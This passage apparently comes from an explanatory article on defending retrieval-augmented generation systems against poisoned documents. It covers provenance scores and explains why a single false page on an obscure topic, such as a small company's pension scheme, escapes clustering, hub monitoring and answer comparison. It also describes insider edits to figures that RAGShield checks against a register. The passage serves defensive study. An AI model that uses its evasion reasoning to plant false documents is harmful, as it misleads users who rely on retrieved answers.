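In the experiments, the planted documents carried a label identifying them as poisoned, which Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. A real attacker's document would more likely count as coming from an unknown source. Even a labelled document would stay in if it had a consistency of 0.56 and a relevance of 0.8, because it would score 0.40. A document from a curated source scores at least 0.45, so the system can never drop it at this stage, even if an attacker has taken over a trusted account.

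Provenance matters most when there is nothing to compare a document with. Suppose an attacker adds one well-written page with a false claim about a small company's pension scheme, and no other document in the collection mentions the scheme. The page's wording and embedding length are normal, and there are no similar pages for it to cluster with. Monitoring for hubs won't flag it either, because it is retrieved only for questions about that scheme. The language model will rely on it heavily, but it would rely just as heavily on a genuine page that was the only source.

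Comparing answers doesn't help, because no other passage contradicts the claim. Choudhary and colleagues note that even a tie between one correct and one false passage can't be resolved without outside information, and here there is no correct passage. The language model's own knowledge is unlikely to cover such an obscure subject, which Tan and colleagues give as a reason why defences that depend on that knowledge can fail.

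An operator can still check whether the page came from the company or from a new, anonymous account. If the source can't be verified, the system could leave the page out of its answers or tell the user that the claim rests on one unverified source. Either policy would also affect honest newcomers, who may be the first to document a subject, so the operator has to decide how much useful information to give up.

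A trustworthy source can also supply false information. Mohanty and colleagues describe a separate project, RAGShield, which deals with insiders who alter figures in genuine documents, for example by changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. Such an edit barely changes the document's embedding, and the document's source still looks legitimate. RAGShield therefore checks the numbers against a register compiled from several sources. This is practical for published tax figures, but the figures for a small company's pension scheme may not appear in any register.
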